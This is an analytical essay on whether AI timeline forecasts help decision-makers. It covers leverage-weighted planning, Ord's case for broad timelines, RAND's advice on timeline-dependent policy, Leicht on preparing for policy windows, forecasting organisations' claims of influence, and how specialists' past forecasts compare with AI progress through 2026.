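Levin illustrates this with estimates from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to Levin, Greenblatt sees roughly a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by September 2028, and a 50% chance by March 2031. But Greenblatt assigns only about 15% of the total importance of all decisions to those made before 2029, and 40% to those made after 2036.

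Levin then adjusts these shares for leverage, meaning how much one person's work can affect the outcome in each period. He gives extra weight to early dates because few people work on the problem now, and because people planning for the near future have a fair idea which companies, techniques and politicians will matter.

| Period | Importance of decisions (Greenblatt) | Leverage (Levin) | Adjusted share |
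|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

His example is a person deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028 or go straight into a policy job. The degree would make her 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and have no effect after that. If she plans around a single date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, she is choosing between seven years of ordinary work and five years at 1.4 times the value, which are equal.

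With Greenblatt's shares, the two options no longer tie. The job scores 60, because she works through the first three periods, which hold 60% of the importance. If she studies instead, she misses the first 15%, but her work is worth 1.4 times as much through the next 45%. That gives the degree a score of 63, so she should study. With the adjusted shares, the job scores about 87 and the degree about 61, so she should take the job.

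Levin warns that his leverage figures, which he adapted from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question, may be totally wrong. The student's choice depends more on these figures than on the dates, so she would learn more from a better estimate of leverage than from a better timeline. The job is the better choice if early work counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in 2029–2036. If Levin's figure of 3 is right, the share of importance before 2029 could fall from 15% to just over 6%, and she should still take the job.

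Levin's kind of forecast is also much harder to check. People can test what an AI system does, even if they disagree about whether it counts as AGI, but nobody will be able to measure what share of the important decisions were made between 2029 and 2032. Forecasters who adopt his proposal would be predicting something more useful, but they would have even less chance of learning how accurate they are.

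Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) questions the idea that early work counts for more. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought accepts that different plans suit different dates. Investing in today's leading AI companies and drafting detailed safety plans around existing techniques are most useful if the date is early. Outreach to school pupils, support for candidates in state elections and help for an AI safety community in China all need more time to produce results.

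But Forethought thinks arguments about leverage usually leave out how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover. It estimates that this future would be about 30 to 50% more valuable with a 2035 date than with a 2027 date, mainly because a sudden transition makes it more likely that a handful of people end up controlling everything. On the higher figure, cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

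Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start work now may well manage that, and should concentrate on early dates. It is less convinced that donors can, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well quickly, so it suggests they plan for a date closer to 2035. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. For people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover, Forethought tentatively suggests planning for dates such as 2045.

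These numbers are weak. Two contributors each guessed a few probabilities and multiplied them, and they concede that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have favoured the earliest date. They consider the general point more important than the figures. Their reasoning still leads to a different answer to Levin's fourth question from the one his own multipliers suggest. It also shows that two people with the same timeline may need different plans if one has money to give and the other has skills.

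### Planning when nobody can pin the date down

All of this would justify more forecasting research if that research could narrow the dates, but Ord doubts that it can. In *Broad Timelines*, also published by Forethought, he argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world. Well-informed people from many fields disagree, and anyone who chooses a narrow range has to assume that those who disagree with them have almost no chance of being right. Many of those experts give very wide ranges themselves. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are nearly here, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. In terms of the worked example, he doubts that anyone can supply a forecast that is right 90% of the time.

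He thinks people should still take dates into account by planning for the whole range, and that governments, universities and civil society should do much more to prepare for AI that arrives early. He worries that people who already work on AI risk may be making the opposite mistake, betting on early arrival when they should only be hedging against it, and neglecting projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department.

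Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at about 1 in 5, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. More generally, he guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to have results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

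Toby Ord's evidence for long projects is selective, because he cites two that succeeded and does not count similar ones that failed. His examples are Giving What We Can, the charity-pledge organisation he helped to found in 2009, which now has more than 10,000 members, and his book *The Precipice*. He also accepts that direct work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. So he and Levin differ mainly over how much extra weight to give to early work. Even that difference is modest, since Levin is not sure that the AI safety field as a whole divides its effort very differently from what his own figures imply.

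A community can also pay for several plans at once, which an individual usually can't. Suppose the funder in the earlier example splits its money equally between plans A and B. If half the money produces half the results, the split is worth 5.7, which is no improvement. But the first grants in an area often do the most good. If half the money produces 70% of each plan's results, the split is worth 0.7 × (10 + 2) = 8.4 when the decisions come early and 0.7 × (3 + 8) = 7.7 when they come late. The average is about 8.0, well above the 6.94 from following a 70% forecast and backing one plan. The forecast might still justify moving some money from one plan to the other, but abandoning either would be a mistake.

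Ord's portfolio can therefore serve the same purpose as Elmore's robust plan, even if no single project in it is robust. Setting each project's share requires a rough forecast, but a slightly better one would help little.

A group can also give up too much good for the sake of robustness. One mistake that Ord discussed with Wiblin in August 2026 is choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. Suppose plan C yields only 5.5 in both cases. At worst, a group that chose it would fall 4.5 short of what it could have had, compared with 5 for plan A and 8 for plan B. A group that minimised regret would therefore choose C, although A does better on average.

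Ord also expects many ministers to misuse an honest statement of uncertainty. A minister who is told that AI might transform the world next year or decades from now may adopt the date that suits her, since the experts can't rule it out. Ord compares her to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Ord gives the example of US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, where officials had to weigh when transformative AI might arrive. If it arrives soon, the restrictions may keep China behind at the crucial time. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and the restrictions may have helped it catch up. According to Ord, the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. Anyone who supports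 the controls is relying on some forecast, even if they never state it.

### Which policies depend on the date

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sorts government policies by how much they depend on timelines. The authors work at RAND, an American policy research organisation. They used language models to draft most of the text, then checked and revised it themselves.

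They think some measures are worth taking whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or comes from a different kind of technology. A government should hire people who understand AI, learn to test AI systems, track how fast they improve and set up forums for talks with other countries. It should also support research and training steadily, because stopping and starting with every new forecast wastes money.

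Other policies make sense only on some timelines. A government that imposes strict safety requirements in the near term is assuming that powerful AI is close, while one that waits to see what happens to jobs is assuming that it has time. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state such assumptions openly and revisit them as evidence comes in.

They would tie many policies to events instead of dates. Security measures should respond to what AI systems have been shown to do, and governments should prepare for the earlier of the plausible dates, since being caught unprepared does far more harm than building a testing laboratory too soon. Governments can base help for workers on measured job losses and falling wages, but the laws and agencies needed to deliver it take years to set up, so some of the work has to start before the job losses appear. If a new benefits system takes four years to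 build, officials need at least a rough idea of whether mass unemployment could arrive within four years. Dates matter most for policies like this one, which take longer to prepare than the warning is likely to allow.

The paper also sets out the case against always planning for early arrival. Rules that come too soon can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. If a small chance of catastrophe is always reason enough to act, it can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

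Sarma and colleagues side with Elmore on fine differences in dates, calling the gap between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". That may be right for an agency that would be building up its technical staff in either case. It is less convincing for a lobbyist, because a new president takes office between those dates. Sarma and colleagues also warn that many of the preparations they recommend will not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. A three-year programme that starts in 2026 would be finished in time for AGI in 2030 but not in 2027.

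They then argue that even if the best strategy is to stay adaptable, better forecasting helps governments notice when to adapt. Researchers can work out which signs to watch, and build tests that distinguish real progress from merely learning the test. The aim is to reduce the risk of surprise, with less effort spent on predicting a particular year. They suggest watching for signs such as AI systems completing, without help, software projects that last several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Either should make officials revise any plan that assumes a long wait.

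This kind of forecasting is more achievable than the kind Ord doubts, because a person watching for these signs doesn't have to know years ahead when they will appear. But its value still depends on whether officials respond. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They still advise governments not to commit to a particular response in advance, because the right one will depend on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. An official who follows that advice can see a sign appear and still do nothing.

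## The view that forecasts must be turned into advice decision-makers can use

Some people treat forecasting and outreach as parts of one job. They think that good AI forecasts already exist and that many officials would listen, but that too few people work out what a forecast means for the choices a particular official faces.

Levin came close to this view in his first reply to Elmore. He wrote that research giving AI forecasts an empirical basis had already been very useful in drawing attention to AGI, including from people in government who would otherwise have been busy with other problems. He named no official or decision to support this. He later added that statistical models sometimes give later dates than the talk at AI companies and Bay Area house parties, so a careful forecast can also calm someone who has heard only that talk.

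Benjamin Todd suspected that Elmore's complaint was aimed at his own articles on timelines. He answered that he writes for the wider world, where most people do not know the arguments for shorter timelines, and not for insiders. He uses the term AGI because outsiders know it. For planning strategy, he thinks it is usually better to discuss particular abilities and the effects people worry about. His articles may convince a minister that AGI could be near, but she would still need advice on what to do about it.

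Elmore replied that she hadn't been thinking of him. She also tried to exempt *AI 2027* from her criticism. Ozzie Gooen had pointed out that besides giving a date, it describes in detail what a world with short timelines would look like.

### The gap between forecasters and campaigners

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes the fullest argument for this view in *Powerless Predictions* (May 2025). He describes the field as a pipeline. At one end are forecasters and research groups such as Epoch and METR, which measure AI progress, and he thinks their work is often the best the field produces. At the other end are organisations that draft policies and lobby for them. He argues that almost nobody in between works out what the forecasts imply for political strategy, such as which allies to seek and which proposals to prepare. As a result, the forecasts mostly serve as publicity, and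 the campaigners plan for current politics.

Leicht considers two other explanations for the weak results. The first is that people who worry about AI would rather think than lobby. He believes this was once true, but that a decent number of organisations now do serious policy work. The head of CeSIA, who wants at least as many advocates as researchers, would presumably disagree. The second is that the strategy work happens in private. Leicht doubts this because, if it did, earlier campaigns would have reflected the forecasts better, and because safety advocates have rarely kept their other sensitive plans private.

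His evidence is a list of things that he thinks campaigners failed to foresee in 2023 and 2024.

| What campaigners failed to foresee | What he thinks followed |
|---|---|
| AI became more useful to business, which changed what governments wanted from it | The international AI safety summits failed at France's hands |
| Close ties to political parties made AI policy more partisan | President Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, and the US AI Safety Institute was in danger |
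| The computing power used to train a model became a less precise guide for legislation | This contributed to the veto of SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill |
| Companies had reasons of their own to guard against near-term misuse | Campaigners exaggerated near-term harms and lost credibility |

Leicht drew up this list afterwards, and he doesn't identify a forecast that campaigners had and ignored. Forecasts of AI progress would have helped more with some of these failures than with others. Anyone who expected AI to become much more useful could have guessed that governments would want the investment. Those who followed how quickly developers were getting more out of the same computing power could have seen that a legal threshold based on it would become outdated. But nobody could have used an AI timeline to predict which party would win the White House in 2024. Campaigners needed political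 forecasts for that, and AI specialists have no obvious advantage in making them.

It is also unclear whether better strategy would have won. SB-1047 reached the governor's desk. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* counts AI bills that almost passed among the tangible results that forecasting lacks. By that standard, a bill like this could count as a success for advocacy, while by Leicht's it could count as a failure.

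### Preparing for policy windows

A policy window is a short period when a problem has political attention and a prepared proposal can pass. Leicht expects windows in AI policy to open around events such as the first major misuse of an AI system or the first job losses the public notices. He thinks that at other times, the money to be made from AI and rivalry between countries outweigh even clever advocacy.

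Many policy professionals would reply that preparation is mostly wasted, because in their experience an hour of reacting to events is worth more than ten hours of planning. Leicht thinks AI differs from most policy areas in two ways. First, a proposal can go out of date during drafting. Suppose a group campaigns for a law to stop companies from releasing open models (ones anyone can download) above a certain level of ability. If a company releases such a model before the law passes and little happens, the group's case weakens. Second, politicians still know little about AI and their parties have few settled positions on it, so a single event can change their minds much more than it would on taxation or abortion.

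A policy window may also open for a proposal that campaigners haven't drafted. If the first shock is a wave of layoffs at call centres, legislators will want a bill about jobs, and a group whose only draft deals with dangerous pathogens will have little to offer them. Campaigners need to know which kind of event is likely to come first and roughly when, and a forecast of the year AGI will arrive doesn't directly provide either.

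### Whether an organisation should bet on one forecast

Some policy organisations already read the major forecasts and send staff to workshops with forecasters. Leicht thinks this is better than nothing but not enough. He wants each organisation to choose one prediction about how AI will develop and to build its alliances, hiring and public image around it. An organisation that expects job losses to come first would work with unions and with the pro-labour politicians in each party. It would propose policies that combine help for displaced workers with its existing safety aims. When the layoffs came, it would already have a record on jobs, whereas a group that took up the subject only then would look opportunistic, and the unions would lead the debate without it.

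Leicht admits that an organisation that bets on the wrong trajectory could become nearly obsolete. He accepts that risk because other organisations would have bet on different trajectories, so somebody would be ready whatever happened.

An example shows how much that argument depends on the organisations spreading out. Suppose there is a 40% chance that job losses open the first window, a 30% chance that misuse does, a 20% chance that an AI system escaping its developer's control does, and a 10% chance that no window opens. An organisation does 10 units of good if it has prepared for the right window and none if it has prepared for the wrong one. A generalist does 2 units whichever window opens.

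| Strategy | Expected good | Chance of achieving nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on job losses | 4.0 | 60% |
| Bet on misuse | 3.0 | 70% |
| Bet on loss of control | 2.0 | 80% |
| Stay general | 1.8 | 10% |

Even the least likely of the three bets does slightly better on average than staying general. So Leicht does not need very accurate forecasts, and he claims only that serious AI policy organisations can forecast better than most of their competitors. But a director who takes his advice has at least a 60% chance of achieving nothing.

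Three organisations that make three different bets do 9 units of good between them on average, compared with 5.4 for three generalists. If all three bet on job losses, and the second and third to arrive add only 2 units each, the average is 5.6 and there is a 60% chance that nobody is ready. Leicht trusts funding, public attention and private ingenuity to spread the bets. That may be optimistic, since these organisations read many of the same forecasts. A funder could pay for a set of different bets, but it would have to support some groups for years without seeing results, and until a window opened it could not easily tell which bets were bad and which only needed more time.

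The numbers in the example are invented, and the result depends on how much better a prepared specialist does than a generalist. If the specialist does only 4 units of good, the bet on job losses is worth 1.6 and staying general is better. Leicht's only evidence on this point is that groups that tied AI to national security have had some success. He calls this a decent proof of concept but isn't sure national security is a narrow enough theme to count as a bet.

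His own example also has two of the problems he describes. He blames close ties to political parties for part of the backlash against AI safety, and an alliance with unions could cause the same problem, even if the organisation seeks support from politicians in every party. Unions may also be suspicious of a group that took up their cause because of a forecast.

Sarma and colleagues want governments to stay adaptable, which may not conflict with Leicht's view. A government has to function whichever timeline turns out to be right, whereas a campaign group that guesses wrong can close and its staff can find other jobs.

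### Why officials leave forecasts unused

An organisation with the right forecast still has to get it to a minister. The executive director of the Swift Centre, which runs forecasting projects for governments and companies, used to be a senior policy adviser at the UK Treasury and worked there with ministers who could not read a graph properly. According to the director, if an adviser puts a bare percentage in a briefing for a secretary of state, her private office or a senior official will probably send the paper back as too technical, and if the number does reach her, she probably won't know what to do with it.

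Forecasters also tend to answer questions that officials have not asked. They may spend weeks on the exact wording of a question, while senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. People who have built AI forecasting tools told the Swift Centre's director that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.

The director still thinks that numbers are useful inside a meeting. Two advisers who both call an event "likely" appear to agree. If one writes 80% and the other 40%, they have found a disagreement they should discuss before the minister decides. That discussion could improve the final briefing even if the briefing contains no percentages.

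A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, made a similar case in a comment under *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. The grantmaker had looked into a grant to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed saw good forecasts as a by-product and thought the main benefit came from the work of making them, such as choosing useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open. The grantmaker knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%, and thought further spending on precise calibration was probably not worthwhile.

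*How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a research review by the foreign policy group fp21, argues more hopefully that even slight improvements in policymakers' accuracy could matter a great deal in national security, where a single decision can have huge consequences, although much of the research is still immature. Moving a forecast from 63% to 65% changes a decision only if the official's threshold for acting lies between the two. An agency that makes thousands of decisions will face a few such cases, and one of them might be very important. But an official who has never thought about how likely AGI would have to be before she acted gains nothing from the extra precision.

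The Swift Centre has an interest in this argument, because most of its income comes from helping organisations use forecasts. But its director has some evidence of demand. The team that trains the UK's 50,000 policy officials wanted forecasting workshops, and so did the Bank of England. The director could not find a funder for the workshops, or even for the six months needed to get through procurement. A funder later paid the Swift Centre to study why institutions do not use forecasts. Officials may still ignore what they learn in a workshop, but it seems odd to fund that study and not the workshops that officials had asked for.

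### Rewriting a forecast as advice

Forecasts also go unused, according to Sarma and colleagues at RAND, because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether her actions would change that chance. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead, such as how the expected date would change under a different investment plan or diplomatic strategy. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that decision-makers often find conditional forecasts of policies the most helpful kind, and says prediction markets have no good way to produce them.

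Conditional forecasts are easy to misread. Governments are more likely to make safety testing compulsory after AI has caused serious harm. A forecaster might therefore expect more disasters in futures where testing is compulsory than in futures where it isn't, even if testing prevents some of them. An official deciding whether to make testing compulsory needs to know what the law itself would change, which is harder to estimate.

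Suppose an adviser wants to turn Greenblatt's forecast of a roughly 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by September 2028 into advice for the head of a government body that tests AI models. The head has to decide whether to request money for a larger testing team this year or next. Her staff estimate that the team has an 80% chance of being ready by September 2028 if the money comes this year and a 30% chance if it comes next year (both figures are invented). If the speed of hiring does not depend on the speed of AI progress, the adviser can multiply the probabilities.

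| When the money comes | Chance the team is not ready by September 2028 | Chance the team is not ready and AI has automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| This year | 20% | 5% |
| Next year | 70% | 17.5% |

The adviser could then write: "If you ask for the money this year instead of next, the chance that AI research is fully automated by September 2028 and we have no team ready falls from 17.5% to 5%. If AI is doing more than half of the research at any leading company before the money arrives, meet within a week to decide whether to borrow staff from other agencies."

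The official can now weigh a reduction of 12.5 percentage points against the cost of the team. A sceptical colleague who puts the chance of automation at 10% instead of 25% would get a reduction of 5 points, so they can check whether their disagreement affects the request. The calculation also depends heavily on how fast the team can hire, and the official's department knows much more about that than any AI forecaster. So the adviser needs to understand both AI forecasts and government recruitment, and Leicht thinks the field has very few people who can do this work.

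The trigger in the second sentence is one of the signs Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) says that probabilities are useful in any decision made under uncertainty if people update them as new information arrives. A trigger of this kind shows a busy official which news should make her reconsider. But the companies hold the best data on how much of their research AI is doing, and unless they share it, the official may not find out that they have passed the halfway mark.

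Some officials will not accept any probability estimate for AGI. For them, Sarma and colleagues recommend the approach that military planners take to a conflict over Taiwan. The planners may disagree about how likely the conflict is, but they prepare for it because it is plausible and would be very serious. Agencies could add the early arrival of AGI to the list of emergencies they already plan for. Such planning rarely happens without an order from senior officials, so someone would still have to persuade those officials. Two officials who accept the same forecast may also reasonably choose differently, since their aims, budgets and tolerance for risk can differ.

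### What forecasters can show for their influence

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says it already advises people with power. In his 2026 reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, he wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' capability scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company will use as its models become more capable. Much of this work concerned how much AI raises the risk of biological attacks and what would reduce that risk. Many details of this work, and of the institute's advice to US national security officials, are confidential. The institute has also given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office and the UK's science and technology department.

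He could publicly point to citations, including in the *International AI Safety Report* and *The Economist*. A citation shows that an author found the institute's work worth mentioning, but not that it changed anyone's decision.

His best public example is a grant programme. In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, but progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better benchmarks. The institute heard that its tournament had played a part, and the funder's public announcement cites it. Outsiders can check the citation, but not how much difference the tournament made. The funder also already took AI risk seriously and had commissioned other research from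 the institute, so the example is weak evidence that forecasts influence ministers.

A commenter objected that saying forecasting has informed a policy isn't enough, because nobody had shown whether the effect was good or bad. The chief executive broadly agreed. He said the institute shows confidential case studies to its funders, who judge what the work was worth, and that he hopes to publish more of them. This gives the funders some protection but doesn't help anyone else. The former Manifold forecaster who wrote the original post offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the evidence. He also suggested that the institute estimate how much money each changed decision was worth and how much more likely its advice had made the change.

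The chief executive thinks the fair comparison is with think tanks and public data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure. The Manifold forecaster objected that this gives a donor no reason to choose forecasting over other work whose benefits are hard to trace. Coefficient Giving has closed its separate forecasting fund, and one commenter expects forecasting grants will now have to meet the same criteria as its other grants.

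Influence on AI companies could even be harmful. When the Swift Centre mentioned under the same post that it had helped leading AI companies make decisions, a commenter replied that this was probably bad for the world, but said they lacked the information to be sure. Someone in the thread weakly believed that any work with AI companies, except perhaps Anthropic, speeds up dangerous development, but thought the opposite case almost as strong. The Swift Centre could not give details but hinted that the work included things like testing models for dangerous behaviour. Another critic suspected that the Forecasting Research Institute had weakened companies' safety policies, because superforecasters in its 2023 tournament gave AI only about a 1% chance of causing human extinction. The institute's chief executive answered that its work on these policies had mostly concerned biological and cyber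 risks, on which superforecasters and specialists have tended to agree. Outsiders can't settle either dispute without seeing the advice and what the companies did with it.

The economist Eva Vivalt, who helps to run a platform for forecasts in social science, proposed that forecasters pool their confidential projects and roughly estimate what the projects achieved. She knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts change decisions but was planning one. Such a trial could show whether forecasts lead people to choose differently, but researchers would also have to see how the decisions turned out to learn whether people chose better. For decisions about AGI, that may take too long to be useful.

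## How accurate forecasts by AI specialists have been

Elmore wants decision-makers to learn what insiders know, and Leicht wants campaigners to build their strategies around insiders' forecasts. Both ideas depend on how much insiders agree and how often they have been right. Most insiders agree that AI is improving fast, and over the past two years it improved faster than most of them expected. They disagree about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

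### What specialists expect

In 2026, several groups forecast when AGI or something close to it would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, along with superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave the earliest dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published its latest forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In February, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety gave dates before a summit on existential risk. Sarma and colleagues also describe two older sets of forecasts, one from a 2023 survey of published AI researchers and one from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

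| Who forecast | What they forecast | When they expect it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI | Probably during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2033 |
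| Metaculus forecasters, 2025 | Several definitions, some of which require robots | About 2030 |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | A commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

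The institute's date of 2050 is easy to misquote because it assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying the panel's conditional figures by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On that rough calculation, AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s.

Some of the differences in the table come from definitions. The same researchers gave 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

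The safety leaders' date is much earlier than the panel's, more likely because of who answered than because of how each group defined AGI. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on AI safety, so a summit for leaders of that field will tend to attract them. Definitions probably don't explain the gap, because the safety leaders' definition includes manual jobs, and several of the leaders said this had made their dates later.

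Smaller polls of researchers also show a wide spread of forecasts. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) covers an October survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% of respondents thought it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, but 52% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough.

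The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project's model had given this much AI-driven acceleration less than a 4% chance, even on its most aggressive settings. Other people who follow AI closely were also surprised. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

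Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the main index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more remarkable than it is. Anyone who tells an official that AI could automate AI research in 2027 should also say how much of the evidence for that date is secret.

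Company leaders have also moved their dates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects AGI within two to three years, down from the five to ten he gave in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that by AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. Hassabis has acknowledged that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. That may be a good reason to speak urgently, but it makes his dates harder for a minister to interpret.

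### How past forecasts turned out

Some forecasts on narrower questions can already be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters and covered 172 questions. One question asked whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025, after superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

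In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares many later forecasts, including his own as a member of the institute's expert panel, with what happened. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) provide another comparison in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which relays the panel's forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

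| Question | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| FrontierMath score | 50% chance of reaching 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | Apparently in September 2026, though the proof awaits validation |
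| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

Almost all of the institute's panellists gave their forecasts in 2025 or 2026. Their forecast in the first row comes from a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, so within three weeks of that date AI had made most of the progress they expected for the year. The 2054 date comes from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers. Todd himself gave the mathematics result a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

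A single surprise proves little, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3% should still happen about once in 43 times. Nearly all the misses were in the same direction, which is more worrying. But they aren't independent tests, because someone who underestimates the general pace of AI progress will get all these questions wrong, much as someone who underestimates inflation will be wrong about rent, bread and fuel.

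Todd thinks the main mistake was misjudging the trend. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. Many of his own forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the new pace continued. He also forgot that on tests like these a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He believes he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025.

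Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic about AI's abilities, but only slightly. Todd thinks someone who read their six-month predictions as six to eighteen months would have done well. He chose which forecasts to examine, so his review is weaker evidence than if he had scored everyone's predictions.

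*AI 2027* at first erred in the opposite direction. When its authors graded it against events in 2025, they found that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that this average relied heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% of the amount forecast, and the rest of the scenario depends on that speedup.

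The grade soon improved, and by October 2026 Todd was citing an AI Futures Project estimate that progress was at 70 to 90% of the forecast pace. Revenue had exceeded the scenario's forecast, which put the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research by as much as the scenario had forecast for five months later. If METR's estimate is roughly right, anyone who had dismissed that part of the scenario because of the 17% figure would have had to reconsider.

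Kokotajlo's forecasts have also moved both later and earlier. During 2025 he moved his AGI date from about 2027 to about 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought his median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. In August he thought there was an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and in November he thought 2027 was likely.

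Some forecasts are too vague to grade. The investor Nathan Benaich scores the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report*, and counted two of the last ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. His 2026 list ends with "AGI 2027". The blogger Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich does not define AGI, so he and his readers could disagree next year about whether it has arrived.

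### Why a good record on benchmarks says little about AGI

Nobody has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, so people have to judge forecasters on short-range questions. Sarma and colleagues warn that skill at these may not carry over to AGI forecasts. They add that AI researchers often lack forecasting skill, that superforecasters know less about the technology, and that no evidence shows whose opinion should count for more. Older forecasts give little reason to trust expertise alone. In an analysis of 95 AI predictions that Sarma and colleagues cite, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

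Two people can be equally good at forecasting benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Suppose both expect the length of tasks that AI can complete to double every seven months, starting from three hours. One thinks AI will count as AGI when it can complete a month of human work (160 hours), while the other thinks it must manage a project that would take a person ten years (20,000 hours).

| How often the task length doubles | AGI means a month's work | AGI means ten years' work |
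|---|---|---|
| Every 7 months | 3.3 years from now | 7.4 years from now |
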